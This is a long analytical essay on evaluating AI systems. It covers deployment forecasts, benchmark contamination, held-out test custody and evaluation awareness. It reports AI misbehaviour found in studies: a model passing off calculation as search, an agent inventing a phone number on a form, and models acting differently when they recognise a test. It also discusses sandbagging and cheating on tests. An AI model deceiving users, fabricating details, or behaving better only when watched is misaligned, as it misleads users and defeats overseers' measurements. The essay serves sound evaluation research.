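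OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarizes a study that used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The median error in its forecasts of behavior rates was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, an error of that size gives a forecast of about 7 or 15. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts.

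The much simpler forecast that nothing will change did about as well overall. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average accuracy was no better. However, it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Categories with changes this large matter most for a release decision, but a developer learns which ones they are only after the release.

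The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The real rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation rather than from a change in what users asked. They concluded that an exact copy of the production setup would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

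OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered. The researchers fixed them before looking at the production data, but they had updated their method after GPT-5.4's release. OpenAI therefore could not have used these exact forecasts to decide whether to release the model.

A good match between forecast and outcome also doesn't validate the grader, because the grader produced both figures. If it misses half of all deceptive replies, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 can match a measured rate of 10 when the true rate is 20. The outcome also covers only the model's replies, and nobody measured whether users believed the deception or acted on it.

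Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm developers want to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, an AI judge that saw a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original session, past tool responses, read-only network services and the code as it was at the time, the rate rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

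### The evaluation gap and its medical evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how AI systems perform in pre-release tests and in the real world. Policymakers are likely to rely on the report because it draws on more than 100 experts and its advisory panel has members nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Its evidence includes a medical study in which, according to the report, models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 "real interactions".

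That description seems to be wrong. The study, Bhimani, Miller and colleagues' *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (2025), evaluated over 307,000 calls to an AI system that gives patients information, follows up on their care and handles administrative tasks, but doesn't diagnose. It engaged 6,234 US clinicians, and nurses and then physicians reviewed possible errors. Hippocratic AI, which makes the system, says it hired these clinicians to make 307,038 "test calls", and counts 1.85 million calls with patients separately. The 307,000 calls therefore appear to be a test in which clinicians played patients. Such a test can find unsafe responses, but it isn't evidence of how often they occur with real patients.

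*Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) draws on test calls and more than 115 million live interactions with patients, and reports that the live interactions revealed failures that curated data had missed. Patients called on poor phone lines, hinted at what they wanted and changed language mid-call, difficulties that a dataset of clean written questions would not contain.

Bengio and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The warmer models made errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories, 10 to 30 percentage points more often, but had similar benchmark scores. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only during deployment. But the researchers found these errors by testing specially trained models, so better-chosen test items could have revealed them before release.

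An older kind of AI provides a clearer case of test results failing to predict performance in use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) discusses a widely used hospital system that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system had done well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18 per cent of patients. This comparison is more informative than most because whether a patient develops sepsis doesn't depend on what the software predicts.

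The sepsis system is one of 28 cases that Mondal and Bhardwaj collected from education, healthcare, software engineering and law. The cases illustrate several ways good scores can mislead, but they can't show how often this happens, because researchers are less likely to publish a study of a system that works as its scores suggest.

### Long tasks in open settings

An evaluator can also give an AI agent a real task and see how far it gets. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) uses the term *open-world evaluation* for a test on long, messy, real-world tasks, which researchers assess mainly by studying the agent's actions in detail. Such a test usually has only one or a few tasks, and people may help when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA.

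Their project, CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), aims to run such evaluations regularly. In the first, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. Kapoor and colleagues kept the programming easy to test whether the agent could handle the certificates, privacy policy, forms and review process, which programming benchmarks leave out.

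The agent wrote and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to intervene five times, four times because of Apple's rules or technical faults outside the agent's control and once because the agent had lost track of some login details. The evaluation cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

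A pass-or-fail grade would have left out some of the most useful findings. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form, even though it had asked for help with the login details. While waiting for Apple's decision, it reorganised its own work without prompting and cut its running costs from $35 to $3 an hour. Apple approved the finished app even though its sound switch did nothing, so approval by an outside reviewer isn't always a stricter standard than an automated test. Evaluators should find out what reviewers check before using their approval as an outcome.

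One success shows that an agent can do a task, but gives little evidence of how reliably it does so. Even an agent with a 5 per cent chance of success will sometimes succeed on its first attempt. Running the experiment 100 times would give a good estimate of the success rate, but at the same price per run it would cost $100,000, and it would send 100 trivial apps to Apple's reviewers. Kapoor and colleagues stopped both of their practice runs before submission to avoid adding to Apple's queue.

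Such a task is also hard to turn into a shared dataset. Apple can change its rules or use different reviewers. A later agent might find the published account of the experiment and follow it. Another research group might help its agent more readily, and nobody could tell whether a better result came from the agent or the help. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations can't cleanly rank models. They see these evaluations mainly as an early warning of what AI systems will soon be able to do.

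Researchers can still share their records so that others can check the conclusions even if they can't repeat the run. Kapoor and colleagues recommend stating which ability the task measures, recording every intervention and the reason for it, reporting costs, and publishing the agent's logs. Dataset builders could also use the logs to find ideas for ordinary test items. For example, they could write a hundred forms that ask for details the agent doesn't have, test agents on them in a closed environment, and count how often each agent invents an answer.

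### Near and distant outcomes

Choosing an outcome is hard because the easiest outcomes to measure are rarely the ones people care about most. A software company, for example, has several to choose from.

| Outcome | When it is known | What affects it besides the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The patch passes the tests | Minutes | How good the tests are |
| A maintainer accepts the patch | Hours or days | The reviewer's standards |
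| The company releases a new version | Weeks or months | Planning, review and the release schedule |
| Customers benefit | Months or years | Whether they needed the change, and what competitors offer |

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. A dataset could therefore predict AI's effect on coding activity well but greatly overstate its effect on releases.

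A bottleneck could produce a difference of this size. If coding takes 36 per cent of the time needed for a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, the total time falls to

$$0.64 + \frac{0.36}{2.8} \approx 0.77$$

of what it was, which allows about 30 per cent more releases. Better coding models would then help less and less, because even instant coding would raise the number of releases by only 56 per cent. It is also possible that some of the extra code isn't worth releasing. The two explanations have different implications for dataset builders. If there is a bottleneck, the dataset may measure coding perfectly well but needs companions for planning and review. If the code is poor, the dataset's own grading needs to change.

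Distant outcomes also take more data to study. If a dataset is related to a distant outcome only through a near one, and the relationships are linear, then

$$\rho_{\text{dataset, distant}} = \rho_{\text{dataset, near}} \times \rho_{\text{near, distant}}.$$

Correlations of 0.8 and 0.5 give a result of 0.4. An evaluator would need about 7 independent systems for the 95 per cent interval around an observed correlation of 0.8 to exclude zero, and about 25 for a correlation of 0.4. Few organisations have 25 comparable systems in use at the same time.

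In some fields, short-term and long-term outcomes can move in opposite directions. A pupil who uses an AI tutor may finish more exercises today but remember less next month. Mondal and Bhardwaj use the term *temporal collapse* for the error of mistaking short-term or AI-assisted performance for lasting ability. They propose measuring how people's abilities change over time, including how well they perform afterwards without the AI system. Such measurements suit education, where the purpose is learning, but matter less to a company that expects its staff to always have the tool.

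Evaluators should at least name the outcome they used, such as whether maintainers will accept a patch, so that others can test the claim. "Predicts real-world usefulness" could refer to any row of the table. Measuring one near outcome and one distant outcome for the same systems would show where the prediction starts to fail.

### What records of use leave out

Records from deployed systems can be confounded because users choose which system to use for which tasks. Suppose a strong model succeeds on 98 per cent of easy tasks and 80 per cent of hard ones, while a cheaper model succeeds on 95 and 60 per cent. If users give the strong model 80 per cent hard tasks and the cheaper one 90 per cent easy tasks, the records will show the strong model succeeding 84 per cent of the time and the cheaper one 92 per cent, so a dataset that correctly ranked the strong model first would appear to be wrong.

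Comparing success on tasks of similar difficulty would fix the problem in this example if the records describe difficulty well enough. Replaying the same conversations with every model is better because the requests are then identical. But users would ask a more capable model for different things, which replayed conversations can't include.

Many failures also never reach the records. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring after release and cites a US database of medical device incidents. The database contained failures related to patients' race, and these informed official guidelines on which groups to include in trials. However, someone has to notice a failure before reporting it. If one product fails 100 times and its users report half of the failures, while another fails 200 times and its users report a tenth, the safer product will have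 50 reports and the other only 20.

Developers can look for failures that users don't report. OpenAI's alignment blog describes using AI judges to search old conversations for signs that a user's mood worsened. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the company's rules for its models. This helps reviewers decide where to look, but it can't measure how common violations are. If a tenth of conversations showed these signs, they would include only about 18 per cent of those with violations. The search can also miss successful deception, because a deceived user may stay happy.

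Privacy limits who can study these records and which ones they can use. For the ChatGPT forecasts, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software. These may well be the conversations where people discuss confidential matters or do their most important work, so the measured rates might not apply there.

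Outside evaluators can't use the private records, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is useful for a dataset anyone can share, but too inaccurate to settle a close comparison. The forecasts may also be less accurate for other companies' models, because all of the WildChat conversations were with ChatGPT.

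A developer could instead run outside evaluators' graders on its private conversations and publish only the totals. This would protect users better than sharing the conversations, but outsiders would have to trust the developer's choice of conversations unless an auditor could inspect the sample.

### Harms too rare to count

Some of the most important outcomes will rarely appear in any record. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety standards define risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations can therefore be a serious risk if it could kill many people, but a sample of one million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it.

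If evaluators see no failures in $n$ independent conversations, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is approximately

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

For a million conversations, this is three in a million, so a service with a billion conversations a month could still have up to 3,000 failures a month. OpenAI says its method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

Validating a dataset against such harms is harder still. To show that scores predict an outcome, evaluators need some systems that contributed to it and some that didn't. If none of 20 systems has contributed to a mass-casualty attack, the outcome is the same for all of them, so its correlation with any score is undefined.

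Evaluators can use several substitutes. One is to sample dangerous situations more heavily and then correct for it, as Williams and colleagues suggest for future work. If a proportion $w$ of all conversations are in a high-risk group, the overall failure rate is

$$r = w\,r_{\text{high}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{other}}.$$

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is in the high-risk group, and that a model fails in 50 of 100,000 conversations sampled from that group. These failures contribute 0.5 per million to the overall rate. Finding 50 of them by ordinary random sampling would take about 100 million conversations. But if the model also fails in one in a million of the other conversations, the true overall rate is 1.5 per million, three times the estimate from the high-risk group alone. A check of 100,000 other conversations would probably find no failures. The method would also miss a danger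 that a new ability creates if no earlier conversation contains it.

Evaluators can also count milder events that might precede a severe one. An agent that invents a phone number to complete a form might later invent a safety record, and a novice who can grow cells with a model's help has completed one step towards more dangerous work. These events are common enough to study, and uplift trials can measure some of them. But nobody knows how many mild events correspond to one severe event, or whether the ratio stays the same for a more capable model. A developer might also train a model to avoid the mild behaviour that evaluators look for, but leave its cause in place.

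Where even mild events have not been recorded, experts can break a possible disaster into steps and estimate the chance of each. If a disaster requires four steps and the experts overestimate or underestimate every probability by a factor of three, their final figure will be too high or too low by a factor of 81. If a dataset agrees with these estimates, that shows only that it matches expert opinion, and the same experts may have written its items. Evaluators can defend the claim that a model can do one of the steps, but they have no outcome to check the probability of the disaster against.

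## Testing systems that can learn the test items

A dataset that once predicted an outcome well can stop doing so after developers train on its items. Ordinary testing rests on four assumptions: the test doesn't change the subject, the subject doesn't know the items beforehand, it doesn't behave differently because of the test, and it can't reach the measuring apparatus. Anyone who tests a frontier AI system needs to think about these assumptions, as does a teacher who sets an exam, though an engineer who stretches a steel bar to find its strength hardly needs to.

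| Assumption | Steel bar | Student | Frontier AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test doesn't change the subject | Fails if the bar breaks, but another bar from the same batch can replace it | Fails, because students learn from exams | Holds for a fixed copy, but not for later versions that the developer trains on the items or chooses by score |
| The subject doesn't know the items | Holds | Holds if the paper stays secret | Often fails, sometimes without the developer's knowledge |
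| The subject doesn't behave differently because of the test | Holds | Fails in part, because students try harder in exams | Uncertain, because some models can recognise a test |
| The subject can't reach the apparatus | Holds | Holds under supervision | Can fail if an agent has access to files or a network |

An AI model is easier to test than a student in one respect, because answering a question doesn't change its weights (the numbers set by training). An evaluator can ask the same copy the same question a thousand times without earlier attempts affecting later ones. The problem arises between versions, because a developer who has the test items can train the next version on them, and one who has only the scores can still keep whichever version scores best.

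### How test items affect training

A model can learn test items most directly from a public copy. Developers train models on huge collections of web pages, which may include the dataset itself, a forum thread about it or the publications its builders used. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduces MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems that draw on 117 medicinal chemistry papers and patents. In one problem, the model gets early results on compounds that block PRMT5, a protein of interest to cancer researchers, and must predict how three related compounds will behave. The prompt leaves out the later results, but they have been published. Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar como* (2026) reports that OpenAI can't rule out that its models had already been trained on the published sources.

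GPT-6 Astra earned 95.4 per cent of the credit for reconstructing molecules, which it could do from the drawings in the prompt, but only about half for choosing compounds and predicting numerical properties. A model that had memorised the papers should have done better on the numbers. This is weak evidence against widespread memorisation, because some of that half could still come from memory.

Even partial exposure can matter. If a model's true accuracy is $a$, a share $c$ of the items has leaked, and the model gets a proportion $m$ of the leaked items right, its expected score is

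$$a + c\,(m - a).$$

If a model's true accuracy is 50 per cent, but a fifth of the test items have leaked and it answers 90 per cent of those correctly, it will score 58 per cent.

Paraphrases can have the same effect as copies. The question about a teacher's pencils might appear in the training data in French or as a question about crayons, and a developer who deletes only exact copies will miss it. Paraphrases can also come from training on text generated by another AI model that had learned the items.

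Practice on similar tasks is harder to classify. Suppose a developer writes 50,000 new word problems in the style of GSM8K and trains a model on them. No test items have leaked, and the model gets better at short word problems, so a claim about that skill still holds. But its score probably rises more than its general mathematical reasoning, so the score supports a claim about that broader ability less well than before. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, take up a remark by Terence Tao and treat contamination in research mathematics as a spectrum. At one end a model reproduces a published solution, and towards the other it recombines known techniques, as mathematicians often do. They admit it can be hard to say where a given solution belongs.

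Developers can also tune a model to a test without adding anything to the training data. They train many versions, score them all and keep the highest-scoring one, so part of its score comes from good luck on those particular items.

### The best of 20 versions

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, and each has a true accuracy of 50 per cent. The standard error of one version's score on 500 items is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/500}$, or about 2.24 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the truth:

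$$50 + 1.87 \times 2.24 \approx 54.2.$$

The developer can therefore expect to report about 54 per cent for a model that would average 50 per cent on fresh items. Testing 100 versions would raise the expected score only to 55.6 per cent. Using a dataset of 2,000 items would halve the original excess of about 4 points to about 2.

Real versions are unlikely to be this independent or this equal. If all 20 take the same 500 items, they will tend to solve the same ones. When their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the excess also falls to about 2 points. If instead their true accuracies vary as much as the sampling error does, the top scorer will on average be 5.9 points above the mean, and half of that lead will be luck. Choosing by score then finds a better model, but the score overstates its accuracy by about 3 points.

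A leaderboard that allows private tests before publication is prone to this bias. If two companies have equally good models, and one submits a single version while the other tries 20 and publishes the best, the second company will appear to lead by about 4 points. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many versions each company tried. The organiser could publish every result, or test the chosen version again on new items and publish only the new score.

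### Detecting exposure

A dataset's builder can put a *marker string*, a long random code that appears nowhere else, in every file. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. An outsider can also give a model the start of the string, and if the model supplies the rest, it has almost certainly trained on a document containing the string. Both checks miss paraphrases and copies without the string. A model may also have trained on a file without memorising the string, or have learned the string from a page that discusses the dataset but contains none of its items. Asking the model for the items themselves, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, is more direct, but a model can benefit from having trained on an item that it can't recite.

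Evaluators can also rewrite the items, changing the names, numbers or wording, and compare the model's scores on the original and rewritten versions. A drop from 80 to 72 per cent suggests that the model had memorised some of the original wording, though the rewritten items may instead be harder or less clear. To check for this, evaluators can give both versions to an older model whose training ended before the dataset existed. If the older model's score falls by 5 points, only 3 points of the newer model's 8-point drop need another explanation. Rewriting does not detect a model that has learned how to solve each leaked item, because the method still works with new numbers.

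A *parallel test* consists of new items that experts write to the same specification. It can reveal memorised methods as well as memorised wording, and any gain from luck in choosing the best version disappears on the new items. But practice on similar tasks raises both scores, so it doesn't create a gap between them. Parallel tests also need many items. With 500 items in each test, evaluators would detect the 8-point inflation in the earlier example about seven times in ten, but the 4-point gain from choosing among 20 versions only about one time in five.

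Another approach is to use material published after the model's training data ended. Scale AI's *SciPredict*, for example, tests whether models can predict the results of experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, and takes every question from a paper that first appeared online after 31 March 2025. This protection is temporary, because later models can train on those papers. Evaluators also have to trust the developer's stated cut-off date. And a result may be easy to guess from the same laboratory's earlier papers.

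A benchmark of unsolved problems doesn't need a cut-off date. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark has 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, so there is no answer key to leak. But Adamczewski and Bloom don't think controlled testing removes contamination, because much of a solution may already be in the literature. The problems are also too hard to distinguish most systems from one another. With $300 to spend on each problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3 per cent) and the other four systems solved none.

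### Two recent efforts with held-out data

Preventing exposure to test items is easier than proving it happened, provided that a trustworthy party holds the items. NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE) in July 2026 to hold test items as a neutral third party. In one track, data providers submit an original dataset that others can't access, with a task for models to perform on it, and learn how leading models do on that task. In the other, model providers learn how their models compare with others on the same data. NIST tests the models in a closed environment and, according to its *FAQs*, protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

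NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, all combining images with text. One has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials on variants in the human genome, and the third has 3,000 on recognising public safety events in images. The programme began with results from only one model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks, but hasn't set dates because the pace depends on its capacity and on who takes part. For now, NIST warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

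NIST posts the results of every submitted system with the name of the organisation behind it. A company that submitted 20 versions would therefore have 20 published scores, which makes it much harder to select the best one privately on these tests. A company that provides both a dataset and a model would still have an advantage, because it would know its own items. NIST could exclude such results from the comparison or label them.

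DualChem, released in October 2026, is the first benchmark from a partnership between Scale AI and CAISSI that began in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it contains 600 realistic chemistry questions on molecular design, synthesis and related topics. The questions aren't openly harmful requests, but their answers could serve good or bad purposes. Experts curated the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them.

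Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50 per cent accurate, and the best reached about 67 per cent. The models often answered even when they had identified a question as dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Scale has kept the data private because, as its head of policy told FedScoop, models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

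The biology trial showed that accuracy doesn't measure how much a novice gains from a model, which is what Scale wanted to study. Outsiders also can't tell how many of the best models' mistakes on DualChem come from wrong reference answers. FutureHouse could check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam because it had the questions, but outsiders would need Scale's or the government's cooperation to check DualChem's.

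### The dispute over FrontierMath

Holding items back protects a test only from people who can't see them, so readers need to know who has access. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model, claiming a score of about 25 per cent on FrontierMath, and a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding, and that most people had assumed the questions and answers would stay fully private.

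Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see their statements and solutions, except for a set of 50, still being finalised by Epoch, for which OpenAI would receive only the statements. So when OpenAI announced its score for o3, nobody had checked it on problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked. The mathematicians had good reason to feel misled, and Epoch said that it should have been more open with them. The economist Paul Romer wrote of "the collapse of Frontier Math" in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, but that was premature, since Epoch went on using and repairing the benchmark.

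Epoch's main defence was a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems, and OpenAI staff denied that o1 or o3 had benefited from the problems. Critics wanted the promise in writing. One contributor replied that even a written promise wouldn't reassure him much, because he couldn't see how anyone would check it, and developers often train on data without noticing.

A more serious objection in the *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* discussion was that OpenAI could benefit from the problems without training on them. A company that can run a test whenever it likes can try hundreds of small models and design changes and keep the ones that score well. This is again selection by score, and a promise not to train on the problems doesn't rule it out. The company would have far fewer scores to select on if an outside evaluator tested only its finished models.

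Later results give some idea of how much access helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* report separate scores for problems whose solutions OpenAI has and for problems Epoch holds out. OpenAI can see the statements of the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3 but not their solutions, and it can see neither in Tier 4, the hardest set.

| Model and problems | Solutions available to OpenAI | Held out |
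|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

The 10-point gap in Tiers 1–3 is in the direction that learning the items would produce, but its margin of error is about 15 points. The gaps in Tier 4 are in the opposite direction. GPT-5.4 Pro's gap looks large, but with so few problems, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar pattern for GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight problems over two runs, five of them held out. The Tier 4 results don't suggest that access gave OpenAI a large advantage in that tier, but the data for Tiers 1–3 are still consistent with an advantage of 20 points.

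The held-out problems may also be easier or harder than the others. Epoch could allow for this by comparing OpenAI's gap with that of a company that has seen none of the problems:

$$(A_{\text{available}} - A_{\text{held out}})_{\text{OpenAI}} - (A_{\text{available}} - A_{\text{held out}})_{\text{rival}}.$$

If a rival's model scored 50 per cent on the first group in Tiers 1–3 and 44 per cent on the second, 6 points of GPT-5.4 Pro's 10-point gap would probably be due to a difference in difficulty between the groups. The other 4 points would need another explanation.

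The contract also restricts audits. Epoch AI may test any company's model, but it says it can't share the commissioned questions and answers with others without OpenAI's written permission. An outside auditor would therefore need consent from OpenAI, whose own models the benchmark ranks. Outside mathematicians couldn't check the private problems for mistakes either, and errors in 42 per cent of the dataset went uncorrected until June 2026.

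### Secrecy with outside checks

An independent custodian would have no model in the ranking and take no money from a company that does. Government bodies are plausible candidates. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models, and that its agreements with developers support testing in classified environments. It also matters who controls the computers, because if an evaluator sends private items to a model on the developer's servers, the items may stay in the logs unless the developer has agreed not to keep them and honors that agreement.

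Custody costs money, which helps explain why builders accept funding from developers. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion estimated that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Independence also doesn't improve the items. A neutral custodian can hold a faulty dataset for years if nobody else can inspect it.

Confidential audits could deal with that. CAISI is already working on the technical side with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on data that owners can't share. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the research will cover cases in which the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential. Experts still have to read some of the items to audit them, but they could read them on the custodian's premises and publish the error rate and the kinds of fault without publishing the questions. If auditors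 drew 100 of DualChem's 600 questions at random and found 8 faulty, they could report an error rate of 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 15. They could also publish a list of everyone who has had access.

A builder can instead release part of the dataset. Epoch has published 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. If 42 per cent of a dataset is faulty, a random sample of 12 has a 99.9 per cent chance of including at least one faulty problem, although somebody still has to notice the fault. The builder must choose the sample at random, because examples picked for their quality would make the rest of the dataset look better than it is.

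Replacing test problems on a schedule gives outsiders the most to inspect. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics in batches of ten problems, tested five systems between 2 and 5 October 2026. Thirty experts met on 8 and 9 October to grade the anonymised solutions, and the project published the problems, solutions, referee reports and logs on 14 October. The next batch is due in January 2027. Anyone can now audit the October batch, and it no longer matters if developers train on it, as long as nobody uses those problems as a test again.

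The drawback is that scores from different batches are hard to compare. ProofCouncil, a system built on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems in October, two more than in the previous batch. First Proof counts this as an improvement, but the October problems may have been easier. Luck could also explain it, since a system with a steady 80 per cent chance of solving each problem would solve at least two more problems in one batch than in the one before about a fifth of the time. Larger batches would help, though each one would need more expert reviewers.

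Exam boards repeat a few questions, called *anchor items*, in successive papers to see whether one paper is harder than another. A custodian could do the same by publishing most of each batch after use and keeping the anchor items secret for a few rounds. Before testing starts, it could also publish a digital fingerprint of the whole batch, a short code computed from the files. Once the custodian releases all the items, anyone can recompute the code and check that nobody changed a question or an answer after seeing the scores.

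## Testing systems that can recognise or interfere with the test

New, secret test items protect a score only if the system treats the test like any other work and can't access the scorer. Even when no item has leaked, three behaviours can make a score misleading. A system may act differently because it recognises a test. It may also deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or obtain a score without doing the task, which evaluators usually call cheating.

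| Behaviour | Effect on the score | Would more items help? |
|---|---|---|
| Acting differently because it recognises a test | Often makes the system look safer, but can push a score either way | No, the margin of error only shrinks around the wrong figure |
| Deliberately underperforming | Makes the system look less capable | Only in the crude case of a score below chance |
| Obtaining a score without doing the task | Makes the system look more capable if nobody notices, and perhaps less capable if the evaluator counts it as failure | No, if the new items have the same weakness |

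Suppose a model misbehaves on a proportion $r_u$ of the items that it takes for real use, and on a proportion $r_t$ of those it recognises as a test. If it recognises a proportion $q$ of all the items, its measured rate of misbehaviour is

$$(1-q)\,r_u + q\,r_t.$$

Suppose a model misbehaves on 10 per cent of the items it does not recognise as tests and 2 per cent of those it does. If it recognises a fifth of the items, its measured rate is 8.4 per cent. If a later version recognises four-fifths of them, the measured rate falls to 3.6 per cent. The new version looks more than twice as safe, although both misbehave 10 per cent of the time in real use. With 500 items, the margin of error around 3.6 per cent is about 1.6 points. Using 50,000 items would reduce it to 0.16 points, which would make the evaluator more confident in the measured rate without bringing it any closer to the real one.

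### How well models recognise tests

Researchers call a model's recognition of a test *evaluation awareness*. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where each transcript came from. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

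The AUROC, or AUC, measures how well these scores separate tests from real use. It ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model in each company's family had the highest AUROC.

Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, because a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to notice it unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The answers also depended on the question. GPT-5.4 almost never identified a test when asked about the motive behind transcripts from GDPval, the benchmark of professional tasks, but nearly always did when asked about their origin.

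The choice of comparison material also matters. In a separate comparison, six models judged how much transcripts of real use, written by the same six models, resembled a test. All six rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like, and which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in scores. Rewriting the last few turns with another model, as OpenAI does when it replays ChatGPT conversations, did not remove this effect.

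Models that seem to detect a test may also just be recognising the format of a benchmark. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) separated the two by varying format and context independently across 5,733 prompts. The best open model then detected tests with an AUROC of only 0.622, and several models that had seemed to detect them did no better than chance. Some of the awareness that other studies report may therefore be recognition of formats such as multiple-choice questions, which look like an exam wherever they appear.

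Another measure is how often models mention a test unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in tests of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that its developers don't share. They also cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose stated awareness of being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. If models behave differently when they recognise a test, a developer who compares early and late versions of such a model could mistake the change for an improvement in safety.

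Open models mention tests less often. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six of them questions from an honesty benchmark, and at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness of being tested. Training can raise the rate in open models too. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, compared copies of the open model OLMo 3 from three stages of training. The model mentioned being tested about equally often after the first two stages and much more often after the third, in which it learned by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers.

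### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can say that a request looks like a test and still do what it would have done anyway. Bharadwaj summarises work by Goodfire and AISI which found that newer open models more often say they recognise a test, and that this inflates measured safety. However, the experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests that saying so has little effect on the model's behaviour.

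Researchers looked for units inside the open model QwQ-32B whose activity differed when the model was writing about being tested, then held 5,000 of them at the values they usually take on other text. Across the models and benchmarks in the study, stated awareness of being tested fell from 12.6–51.8 per cent to at most 1.4 per cent. Holding the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect.

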